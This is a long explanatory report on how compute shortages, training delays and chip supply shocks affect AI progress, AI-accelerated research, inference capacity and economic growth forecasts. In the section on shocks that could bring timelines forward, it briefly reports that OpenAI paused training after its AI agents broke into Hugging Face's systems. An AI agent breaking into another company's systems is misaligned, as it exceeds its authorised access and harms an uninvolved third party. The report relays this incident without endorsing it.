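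Researchers trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Two other changes helped more as models grew. The larger was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

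The researchers extended these trends and estimated the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and about 350-fold for those of 2023. The second change, a better balance between model size and the amount of data, gave a further 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

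If a developer had adopted the transformer in 2017 and kept its training runs the same size, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have stayed at 77-fold. A competitor that scaled up would have reached 350-fold without inventing anything else, and a forecaster would have recorded the difference as algorithmic progress. If most progress is like this, a chip shortage slows progress in software as well as hardware, and more research labour can't make up for it unless researchers find a different kind of improvement.

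A shortage could also cause researchers to miss good ideas, because an invention that works well only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and is quoted in the Epoch AI essay.

The evidence for scale dependence comes from experiments on small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the researchers extrapolated across several orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also covered only inventions up to 2023 and left out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data. Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from model design, and gains from data may depend less on scale. According to the Epoch AI essay, better data are also the more likely explanation for a recent year in which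 abilities improved although training compute grew little.

### How much AI sped up research in 2026

AI systems took over much of the routine work of AI research within about 18 months. Chan and colleagues collect figures from Anthropic, most of which the company had already published. The share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

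Such shares don't measure how much faster the research went. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt proposed a stricter measure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By his definition, AI speeds up labour fourfold if it helps a company as much as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

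By November the evidence for a large effect was stronger. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the public evidence for this finding comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is lower when it includes other companies' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

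Anthropic's own estimate, in its public August report, was slightly lower and put the effect of AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled. AI's abilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and ρ is zero, research labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up ideas faster, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about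 twelve.

In principle, one could estimate ρ from these numbers. With fixed compute, a threefold speed-up takes 9 times the labour if ρ is zero, 12 times if it is −0.2 and 42 times if it is −0.5, while at −1 no amount of labour is enough. Taken at face value, the staff's figure is consistent with Davidson's range.

But Anthropic's research compute was probably growing too, as Tadepalli argues. If it only doubled while labour rose twelvefold, research would speed up 3.4 times even with ρ = −1. The observed acceleration therefore does little to settle the dispute unless Anthropic publishes how much compute its experiments used.

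METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. The conclusion also concerns a company that can still get more chips. A better test would compare research teams that have the same AI help but different amounts of compute. Developers limited by export controls come closest to allowing that comparison.

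Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, this would require a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, though it has been rising. For now, AI is speeding up research, but the acceleration would probably fade if other inputs stopped growing.

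### What half the chips would cost

The table uses the same formula to show how much software progress would slow, at different levels of AI help, if a company lost half of its experiment compute but kept all its research labour. The last column uses Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ.

| Research labour, as a multiple of the start | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
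| 1 | 31% | 30% | 29% | 27% |
| 10 | 42% | 35% | 29% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 43% | 29% | 1% |

Before AI helps with the research, the figure is about 30 percent in every column. Once AI labour contributes, the figures differ. If labour and compute are complements, a chip shortage hurts a company with many AI researchers more than one with only human staff, because it has more ideas to test per chip. If they are good substitutes, the shortage hardly affects the company with AI researchers.

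A real shortage would probably also reduce the labour, since AI researchers run on chips too. Suppose AI does all the research and a company has half as many chips for both experiments and AI researchers. In the formula, halving both inputs halves the output for every value of ρ. Each further level of algorithms then takes twice as long to reach than it would have without the shortage, or somewhat less than twice as long if λ is below 1.

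The delay from losing half the chips depends on how quickly research would have gone with all of them. If full automation led to the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe, progress that would have taken 18 months would be delayed by at most another 18. If compute held research back so much that the same progress took ten years even with all the chips, losing half could add another ten.

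## What a sudden loss of compute does and what follows when supply returns

A war, an earthquake or a government order could remove much of a developer's compute within days. In 2026, forecasters used the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress, to estimate that a company left with a tenth of its research compute would progress about 6 times more slowly (80 percent interval: 3.5 to 8 times).

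Research compute here includes experiments, AI systems that do research, and final training runs. The forecasters assumed that the company would cut all of these by the same proportion. They also held compute constant in both cases they compared, at the full amount in one and at a tenth of it in the other, so the estimate leaves out any growth in compute that the company would have had without the shock.

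### Why the pace drops at once and then partly recovers

Many models of AI progress multiply all the computation ever used for training by the efficiency of today's algorithms, which works badly for a sudden loss of compute. Dividing the past total by ten exaggerates the slowdown, because it makes a company's best AI model far weaker overnight in the forecast, although the company still has that model. If a forecaster reduces only new computation, the forecast understates the slowdown, because the total hardly changes and every new algorithm still raises the value of all the old training without any further computation.

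The 2026 estimate avoids both errors by treating compute as a flow, an amount used per year. A better algorithm makes later training more effective but does nothing for training already done. The model can be written with four quantities:

- *E* is the effective training compute accumulated so far, which stands for capability.
- *T* is the training compute used per year.
- *S* is the efficiency of the software.
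- *g* is the pace of progress, meaning the growth rate of *E*.

Effective compute accumulates at the rate d*E*/d*t* = *T* × *S*, so:

*g* = *T* × *S* / *E*

When the company loses nine-tenths of *T*, *g* falls to a tenth of its previous value, because *S* and *E* have not yet changed. Researchers then continue to improve the software while *E* grows very slowly, so *S*/*E* rises and *g* recovers. The recovery follows d*g*/d*t* = *g* × (*h* − *g*), where *h* is the growth rate of *T* × *S*, and it ends when capability grows as fast as software does.

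How far the pace recovers depends on how research responds to the loss. Suppose the growth rate of *S* is proportional to compute^α / *S*^β, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. This follows Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms, with α in place of their λ.

Now compare a company that kept all its compute with one that has a tenth, at the moment each reaches the same capability *E*. Let *N* be the slowdown once the recovery is over. The smaller company's *T* × *S* / *E* is *N* times lower, but its *T* is ten times lower, so its software must be 10/*N* times better. Its software improves more slowly because it has 10^α times less research effort and because its next ideas are (10/*N*)^β times harder to find. Multiplying these gives the slowdown:

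*N* = 10^α × (10/*N*)^β

*N* = 10^((α+β)/(1+β))

With α = 0.4 and β = 1.7, the exponent is 2.1/2.7 and *N* is about 6. These values are illustrative, although the value of α matches the AI Futures Model's assumption that multiplying experiment compute by ten multiplies research effort by about 2.5. The smaller company reaches each level of capability with software 1.7 times as efficient, because it has to make up for missing chips with better methods. The slowdown would be only 2.5 times if ideas never became harder to find, and would approach ten times if they became harder to find extremely quickly.

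With the same values, the pace first falls to a tenth of its earlier rate, then recovers to a sixth. Half of this recovery takes about eight months if algorithms were improving tenfold a year before the cut. For smaller losses, the formula gives a slowdown by a factor of 1.7 when half the compute is lost and 2.9 when three-quarters is lost.

Most of the uncertainty in the published range comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody knows well. The estimate of how compute affects research is also weak, because it comes from a poll of AI researchers. The forecast also treats progress as a single endless training run. In practice, companies sometimes train a new model from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the chips, so the real slowdown is probably somewhat larger than the forecast.

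A company that suddenly lost compute could protect its research by cutting service to users. About half of OpenAI's compute served users in 2025, so a company with the same split could lose half its chips and continue all its research, but it would lose most of its revenue. It couldn't do this for long without new investors.

The date of a shock matters as well as its size. In another run of the AI Futures Model, compute stops growing at the start of 2027, and AI takes over all of a developer's coding in 2039 instead of 2030. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the delay is only about a year. The delay is shorter because researchers feel the lack of new chips gradually, and by 2029 little of the work needed to automate coding would remain.

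### If chips stopped coming from Taiwan

A blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of new advanced logic chips, but it would not shut down data centres elsewhere. TSMC's factories in Arizona could still process wafers, but most of its packaging lines are in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could keep making memory, but there would be far fewer processors to attach it to.

Compute would therefore stop growing instead of collapsing, and AI progress would slow over months. Suppose training compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total stock of AI chips, and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold. Without new chips, the growth rate of effective compute would drop by about half, with half of that drop coming within four months. Algorithms would then improve more slowly, because researchers would have no additional chips for experiments.

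After two years the world would have about a tenth of the compute it had expected. This is a milder shock than the tenfold cut, because developers would still have every chip they started with.

The delay after a short blockade depends mostly on whether factory construction continues. Suppose chip output had been growing 2.5-fold a year and stops completely for three months. TSMC's newest lines run near full capacity, so it can't make up the lost production by running them harder. But if construction continues on schedule and output returns to its old path, a tenfold rise in compute comes only about ten days late, because later production far exceeds the three months of lost output. If construction, equipment deliveries and chip design all stop too, the rise comes three months late.

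Even undamaged factories would take time to restart. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so a blockade could cut the factories' electricity and ruin partly finished wafers. A new wafer takes about four months to become a working AI chip.

If factories were destroyed, the delay would be much longer, since Epoch AI puts the lead time for a new factory at four to five years. Samsung and Intel could make some of the missing chips only after Nvidia and Google had adapted their designs. Every developer would also bid for the same equipment.

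A simulation of military strikes on AI development, built on similar assumptions about software, combined such an attack on the supply chain with the loss of 90 percent of the leading laboratory's compute. This delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but by only six months when the strike came just before the system finished training. Both figures come from one person's informal model, though the runs that stop compute growth in 2027 and 2029 show the same pattern.

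### What piles up during a delay

Some people expect fast progress after an interruption because researchers have new ideas waiting, companies have money to spend, and half-finished chips need only their missing parts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in its essay *Cruxes for overhang* that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can return to roughly where they would have been without it.

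Whether they can return depends on what kept accumulating in the meantime. The answer is different if chips stop arriving than if developers stop training while factories keep making chips.

| | Chip supply stops | Training stops, chip supply continues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Accumulate, but more slowly for lack of experiments | Accumulate if research continues |
| Chips | Only those waiting for parts or shipment | Accumulate as long as companies keep buying |
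| Data centre shells and power connections | Accumulate if construction continues | Fill up with new chips |
| Capital | Accumulates if investors stay confident | Accumulates if investors stay confident |
| Factories that nobody built | Missing for years afterwards | No loss unless orders fall |
| Experiments that nobody ran | Lost research time | Lost research time if research stops too |

Empty data centres allow developers to use chips sooner after delivery, but they don't increase the number of chips delivered, which depends on factories ordered years earlier. Unfinished chips have a similarly limited effect. If memory is the missing part, TSMC can store logic dies and package them once memory arrives. Developers then get one large delivery before production returns to normal.

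Researchers can run missed experiments later, but doing so takes chips and months that would otherwise have gone to new experiments. Some research needs no large experiments and can continue through a shortage. Scarcity may also push researchers towards efficient methods they had neglected. If those methods work at larger scale, they become more valuable when chips are plentiful again.

Money is the least certain of these. A cloud company that can't buy chips spends less and rebuilds its cash, provided it hasn't borrowed heavily for buildings that now stand empty. But wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI investment depends on momentum and that a pause would probably end in an "AI winter", a long period of low funding. Wolajacy is arguing against a deliberate pause, and investors might react differently to an earthquake that left demand for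 AI intact. Still, a long interruption could easily leave developers with less capital than they had before.

In the flow model, progress is faster than normal after the missing compute returns, because *T* jumps back to its old value while the software is better than it would normally be at that level of capability. Suppose, with the illustrative values above, that a company loses nine-tenths of its compute for one year and would otherwise have kept up a steady pace, with algorithms improving tenfold a year. During that year it makes about six weeks of normal progress. Afterwards it advances about 1.4 times as fast as normal, but this advantage fades as the company puts its stored algorithms to use. It recovers only about three and a half weeks, so the final delay is almost ten months.

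A halt to all training and research would lead to a larger speedup afterward, as long as chips kept arriving. If compute grew 3.3-fold during a year-long halt, the same formula implies that progress would resume at 3.3 times its earlier pace and settle at about 2.5 times. This is the hardware overhang that people worry about when they discuss pausing AI development. A chip shortage can't produce it, because the extra chips would be missing.

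If AI development catches up rapidly once supply returns, there is less time at each stage, even if transformative AI arrives later. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof warns that a pause that ends before the most critical period may add no time to that period and could even shorten it. felipecalerof therefore prefers limits that governments can tighten or loosen gradually.

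### The search for overhang in other technologies

If delays usually led to rapid progress afterward, the history of technology should contain many examples. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for them in several hundred graphs from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies of technological progress. To count as an example, a technology had to have been stopped by an outside event while its main input kept improving, and then to have returned quickly to its old trend.

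The closest case was the land speed record. Drivers stopped setting records in 1939 because of the Second World War, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Once drivers could get the jet engines that had meanwhile been developed for aircraft, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Few people were spending money on record cars, so there was little urgency to use jet engines sooner.

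Progress in optical cables paused for a technical reason, although the pause and the full return to trend look like a better match on a graph. The next generation needed three improvements at once, where earlier generations had usually needed one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. OpenAI's recent pretraining may be a similar case, if gw is right that it drew on stored-up research.

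Alcohol in the United States is a rare example of a product that a government banned and then fully legalised. Industry improved a great deal during Prohibition (1920 to 1933), yet Americans drank less just after it than before. Heninger could not find comparable figures for production costs, so this case is weak evidence in either direction.

In the discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, readers of the study proposed the American navy between the world wars as another example of overhang. The reply was that something similar may have happened there, but not in the other great powers' navies. The size of a navy also depends more on how much a country wants to spend than on the state of the technology.

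Heninger offers several reasons why overhang is uncommon. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened after 1974, when American scientists briefly stopped experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that seems to have no future. A ban can also remove the main customers for an input, so the input stops improving too. AI chip makers depend on AI companies in a way that jet engine makers didn't depend on racing drivers.

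The explanation about government bans has little bearing on an earthquake or a blockade, but either event could lead to a loss of investors and workers. A different objection, from a comment on the AI Impacts website, is that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute that keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason to take overhang seriously after a halt to training, but a much weaker one after a shock to chip factories, since cheaper compute depends on them.

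Such a search can miss cases, especially where the old trend was unclear, and few technologies have stopped for purely external reasons. Its results still make a full return to the old trend a poor default assumption. Heninger thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 is a small test of how much a training delay sets a developer back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) called the delay "very substantial" in a race this close, as quoted by StanislavKrym, and said that no incident had prompted it. He also rejected a complete stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

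Lifland's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later. This seems at first to conflict with a sixfold slowdown from losing compute, especially because both results come from the AI Futures Model.

The difference in duration explains only part of the gap. If Anthropic had lost 90% of all its research compute for the same six weeks, its pace would have fallen to about a tenth of normal and it would have lost more than five weeks of progress, still about fifteen times the delay that Lifland calculated.

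Most of the gap comes from differences in which activities stop. Anthropic postponed one training run and lost no chips. It can use the chips reserved for that run to test ideas, give existing models more reinforcement learning or serve customers. The run will also start with better methods. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, six weeks of research makes training about 15 percent more efficient. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting companies continue training during a compulsory test period and restricting only their use of the new model, partly because of this small algorithmic overhang.

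Other estimates fill in the range between a few days and a lasting slowdown.

| Interruption | How long it lasts | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | Six weeks, once | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later |
| Companies wait 14 days before using each new model in AI research | Every new model | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| Companies wait 60 days before using each new model in AI research | Every new model | Superintelligence 126 days later |
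| Companies use at most 15 percent of compute for capability research | From January 2027 | Intelligence explosion about a year later |
| A company loses nine-tenths of its research compute | Permanently | Progress about 6 times slower |

The waiting periods come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A 14-day wait has a much larger effect than Anthropic's six weeks because it applies to each new model and holds back the AI systems that do the research. The effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

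Larsen and Dean (2026) propose the 15 percent limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and call their one-year figure a rough estimate. The company in their example uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, so the limit would cut the compute for that research by more than three quarters. They would move that compute to customers and safety work, whereas a chip shortage would remove it.

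All of these estimates rely on closely related models from the AI Futures Project or its staff, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. An error in how the model links compute to research would affect most of them. Nobody will be able to observe directly whether the estimate of two to three days was right. When it delayed pretraining, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Losing their work could slow the company more than the late start does.

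If a company's chips for one training run arrived late but its other chips kept working, the effect would resemble Anthropic's delay. A blockade or a fire at a major factory would be closer to the bottom of the table, because the company would run short of compute for everything it does.

### When a shock could bring the date forward

Catch-up alone can't make transformative AI arrive earlier than it would have without the shock. In the flow model, a company that loses compute runs fewer experiments, so its software is less efficient on any given date, and so it has a less capable AI model to help with research. When its chips return, it advances faster than a company that never lost compute did at the same level of capability. But the second company reached that level earlier and has had at least as many chips and better software all along, so the gap between them can shrink towards zero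 but can't reverse.

A sudden loss of compute can make transformative AI arrive earlier only if it leaves developers with something they would not otherwise have had. The most obvious possibility is excess chip-making capacity. After losing Taiwan's output, governments might pay for duplicate factories in several countries, and the old factories might then come back into use as well.

Suppose chip output stops for a year and then resumes at 20 percent above the level it would otherwise have reached. If output was growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock of AI chips overtakes its original path about a year and a half after production restarts. Developers would still have to make up for the experiments they missed, so AI capability would overtake its own original path later than the chip stock does, if at all. Such overbuilding could therefore bring transformative AI forward only if it was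 several years away when the shock came.

The assumed 20 percent extra output would also be hard to achieve. If the factories stop expanding during the lost year, output restarts 60 percent below the planned level, and closing that gap with new factories takes years. Manufacturers may not want to build that much, because factories sat idle after the last chip shortage.

A shortage could also lead researchers to a better method that they would have missed with plentiful chips. To hasten transformative AI rather than only reduce the delay, the method would have to keep working at large scale and improve AI by more than the lost experiments would have.

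Slower work might also prevent mistakes that cause long delays. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company had to pause model training after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) says that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace could match or even beat a sprint. But Parrack has in mind a company that slows down deliberately and spends the time on safety. A company that loses its chips in a blockade may have no more time for safety than before, and it will be under pressure to make up what it lost.

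## Whether there is enough compute to put capable AI to work across the economy

A developer can copy a finished AI model almost for free, but running each copy takes chips and electricity, and physical work also takes robots. Capable models could therefore arrive on time and still take years to transform the economy. How long this takes depends on how much work the world's chips can do and whether companies could use more than that.

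### How much text the newest chips could produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens, or short pieces of text, the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model at the time. Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Chips handle each request in two stages. They first process the whole input at once, as fast as their arithmetic speed allows. They then generate the answer one token at a time, and memory speed becomes the limit because they have to fetch the model from memory again for each token. While they wait for memory, they can use their idle arithmetic units to process other users' inputs.

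Suppose *B* users share a rack of 72 chips, and each sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The rack then needs the longer of two times:

- 1.5 × *B* milliseconds for arithmetic
- 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds for moving data

The rack takes 869 milliseconds to fetch the model a thousand times, whether it serves one user or hundreds. With 100 users, it produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, output reaches about 667,000 tokens a second, and the work that grows with the number of users takes as long as fetching the model. Adding more users beyond that point makes everyone wait longer without raising output. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, a rack reaches this point at about 130 users.

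Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65 percent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their stated memory speed. With these corrections, the world's 48,000 Blackwell racks could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests.

| Input and output tokens per request | World capacity at the end of 2025, in output tokens a second | Years until demand exceeds capacity |
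|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 (general use) | 20 billion | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 (long agent tasks) | 500 million | 0 to 0.8 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that demand could be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. That is how much the roughly 14 million programmers who use AI every day would need if they used it as heavily as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple, who may spend up to $300 a day on it. Capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold a year, so the ratio of demand to capacity rises by a factor of 2.9 each year.

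These dates are very uncertain. Epoch AI doesn't know how large the models behind today's demand are, and small models may account for much of the tenfold growth in demand. Prices also changed during that growth. Better software reduces the compute needed per token but also makes new uses worthwhile, so it could either ease or worsen a shortage. The estimate makes two simplifications that roughly cancel out. It leaves out all other AI chips, and it assumes that no Blackwell chip trains models or runs experiments.

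Capacity for agents has recently grown 4.6-fold a year, faster than the estimate assumed. Li calculated that rate in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* from chip sales and an index of how well each chip runs AI models. If that growth continues, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow only 2.2-fold a year, and the longest wait for coding agents would be 4.4 years instead of 3.2.

Developers also compete with their customers for this capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long.

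### Enough agents for more work than there is

About four months after the first estimate, a second one from Epoch AI raised the opposite worry. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many AI chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027. Running the most capable models day and night, those chips could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Running a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could match 8 billion full-time employees.

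If only a fifth of this compute served paying customers, the best models would still do as many hours of work as 28 million to 140 million employees. At current prices, that work would earn AI companies $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye therefore think there could be a glut of AI agents.

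Both estimates could be right. There may be too little compute for long agent tasks in 2026, while the chips of 2027 may provide more than customers will pay for at today's prices. Much depends on how useful an hour of an agent's work is. If the agent makes serious mistakes or needs constant checking, that hour replaces much less than an hour of human work.

### Physical work needs robots

Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that software can spread as fast as chips become available, but factories have to build every robot. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the cost of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and output at perhaps 10,000 a year. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, as happened with solar panels, ten doublings would raise output to about ten million a year and lower the cost to about $11,000.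 At that rate, it would still take a century to build a billion robots, and billions of people do physical work.

AI can affect physical work before there are many robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI systems direct human workers and make them more productive, followed by a stage with robot factories. Forethought expects physical production to speed up later than AI research, and more slowly at first. A chip shortage could delay the first stage, but the number of robot factories may matter more than the supply of chips in the later one.

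### Why the slowest task matters most

Even unlimited AI labour would not raise output without limit if some necessary work stayed slow. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument for AI in a 2017 paper that treated production as a set of complementary tasks, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for too little of another (an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1). As machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and its share of the economy shrinks. Growth then depends on the essential tasks that remain hard to improve, which economists call weak links.

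The formula used above for labour and compute in research shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose AI does a share *s* of all tasks in unlimited amounts, while people keep doing the rest as before. Output can then rise to at most (1 − *s*)^(1/ρ) times its present level.

| Share of tasks AI does without limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
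| 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 10 | 35 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 100 | about 1,200 |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. The limits on output are higher if people move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5 and half of all tasks automated, output could rise up to fourfold instead of twofold.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. As evidence, he points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Despite this gain, the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

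*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measured the effect of past automation in the main sectors of the American economy. It found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that one of Jones and Tonetti's projections puts output only 4 percent higher by 2040, with an explosion in growth perhaps detectable after 2100.

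In their fastest scenario, growth rises to 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then, largely because its author expects automation to come much earlier. The history of computers doesn't settle this dispute, because people still had to decide what to calculate, and AI may take over that task too.

If weak links limit output as much as Jones and Tonetti think, a chip shortage does little to delay the transformation of the economy, because companies couldn't turn many more AI workers into much more output. But if AI can soon do nearly everything, the shortage of chips to run it itself limits output.

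### Two forecasts that disagree by decades

Epoch AI's economic simulation, described in *GATE* (2025), also includes weak links, but its results are far more dramatic. In the simulation, investment buys compute, compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that with σ at about 0.61, economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

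In the simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of the world's output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that value, so reaching it sooner justifies a very large investment. Actual spending on AI chips and data centres was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

Potlogea and Ho don't take the simulation's numbers literally and call its forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They made the simulation more cautious by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the benefits, that investors doubt full automation is possible, and that workers can't move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. The first two assumptions reduced the best level of investment in AI only from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

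In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) started instead from what customers were paying. Erdil estimated that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and treated that as the revenue AI would bring in after automating all their work. Nvidia's sales would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if they kept growing at the same rate. Because fast-growing industries usually slow down, Erdil assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30 percent with each doubling of revenue, which gave a median of about 20 years to reach that level.

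Erdil also expected the first AI systems able to do all remote work to need at least as much compute as the brains of the people they replace. All the brains in the world may perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, roughly 2,000 times as many as Nvidia's data centre chips could at the end of 2024. The world's stock of AI compute would close that gap by 2031 if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, or by 2033 if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Erdil's later date therefore depends on a large slowdown in chip supply or spending, as well as on a very rough estimate of how many operations a brain performs.

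GATE leaves out the possibility of an explosion in AI progress from AI improving its own software without more chips, and Erdil gave a tenfold acceleration of this kind only about a 10 percent chance over the next decade. The two forecasts therefore don't differ much on this point. In both, automation also speeds up the economy.

GATE and Erdil differ mainly over when that feedback starts and who pays for it. In GATE, investors foresee the value of automation and spend trillions before they have seen any of it. In Erdil's account, investors spend more as revenue grows, and growth accelerates only after AI has taken over much of the economy. GATE also leaves out the time companies need to adopt AI and the robots needed for manual work. Even investors as optimistic as those in GATE couldn't have spent $25 trillion on compute in 2025, because the chip factories didn't exist.

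### What revenue has done since Erdil's forecast

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew much faster than Erdil's assumption implies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts it at a yearly rate of $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026. Revenue had grown 3.1-fold in 2024, so under Erdil's rule growth should have slowed to about 30 percent a year after these four doublings. Instead, revenue grew at a rate of 7.5-fold a year in the first seven months of 2026.

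This comparison is somewhat unfair to Erdil, whose rule was meant for the whole AI industry. The two companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of that industry. Anthropic also counts all the revenue from sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own portion. Growth may be slowing, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but then took about four months to double again. You and Bye also consider it possible that coding agents caused a one-time burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

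Revenue per chip gives more support to Erdil, who estimated it at about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent and saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $12,000 per H100 equivalent available to it. If the two companies' compute then grew at a fourfold annual rate, their revenue per chip rose by about half in the first seven months of 2026. Scarcity may explain part of that rise, because renting chips also became more expensive.

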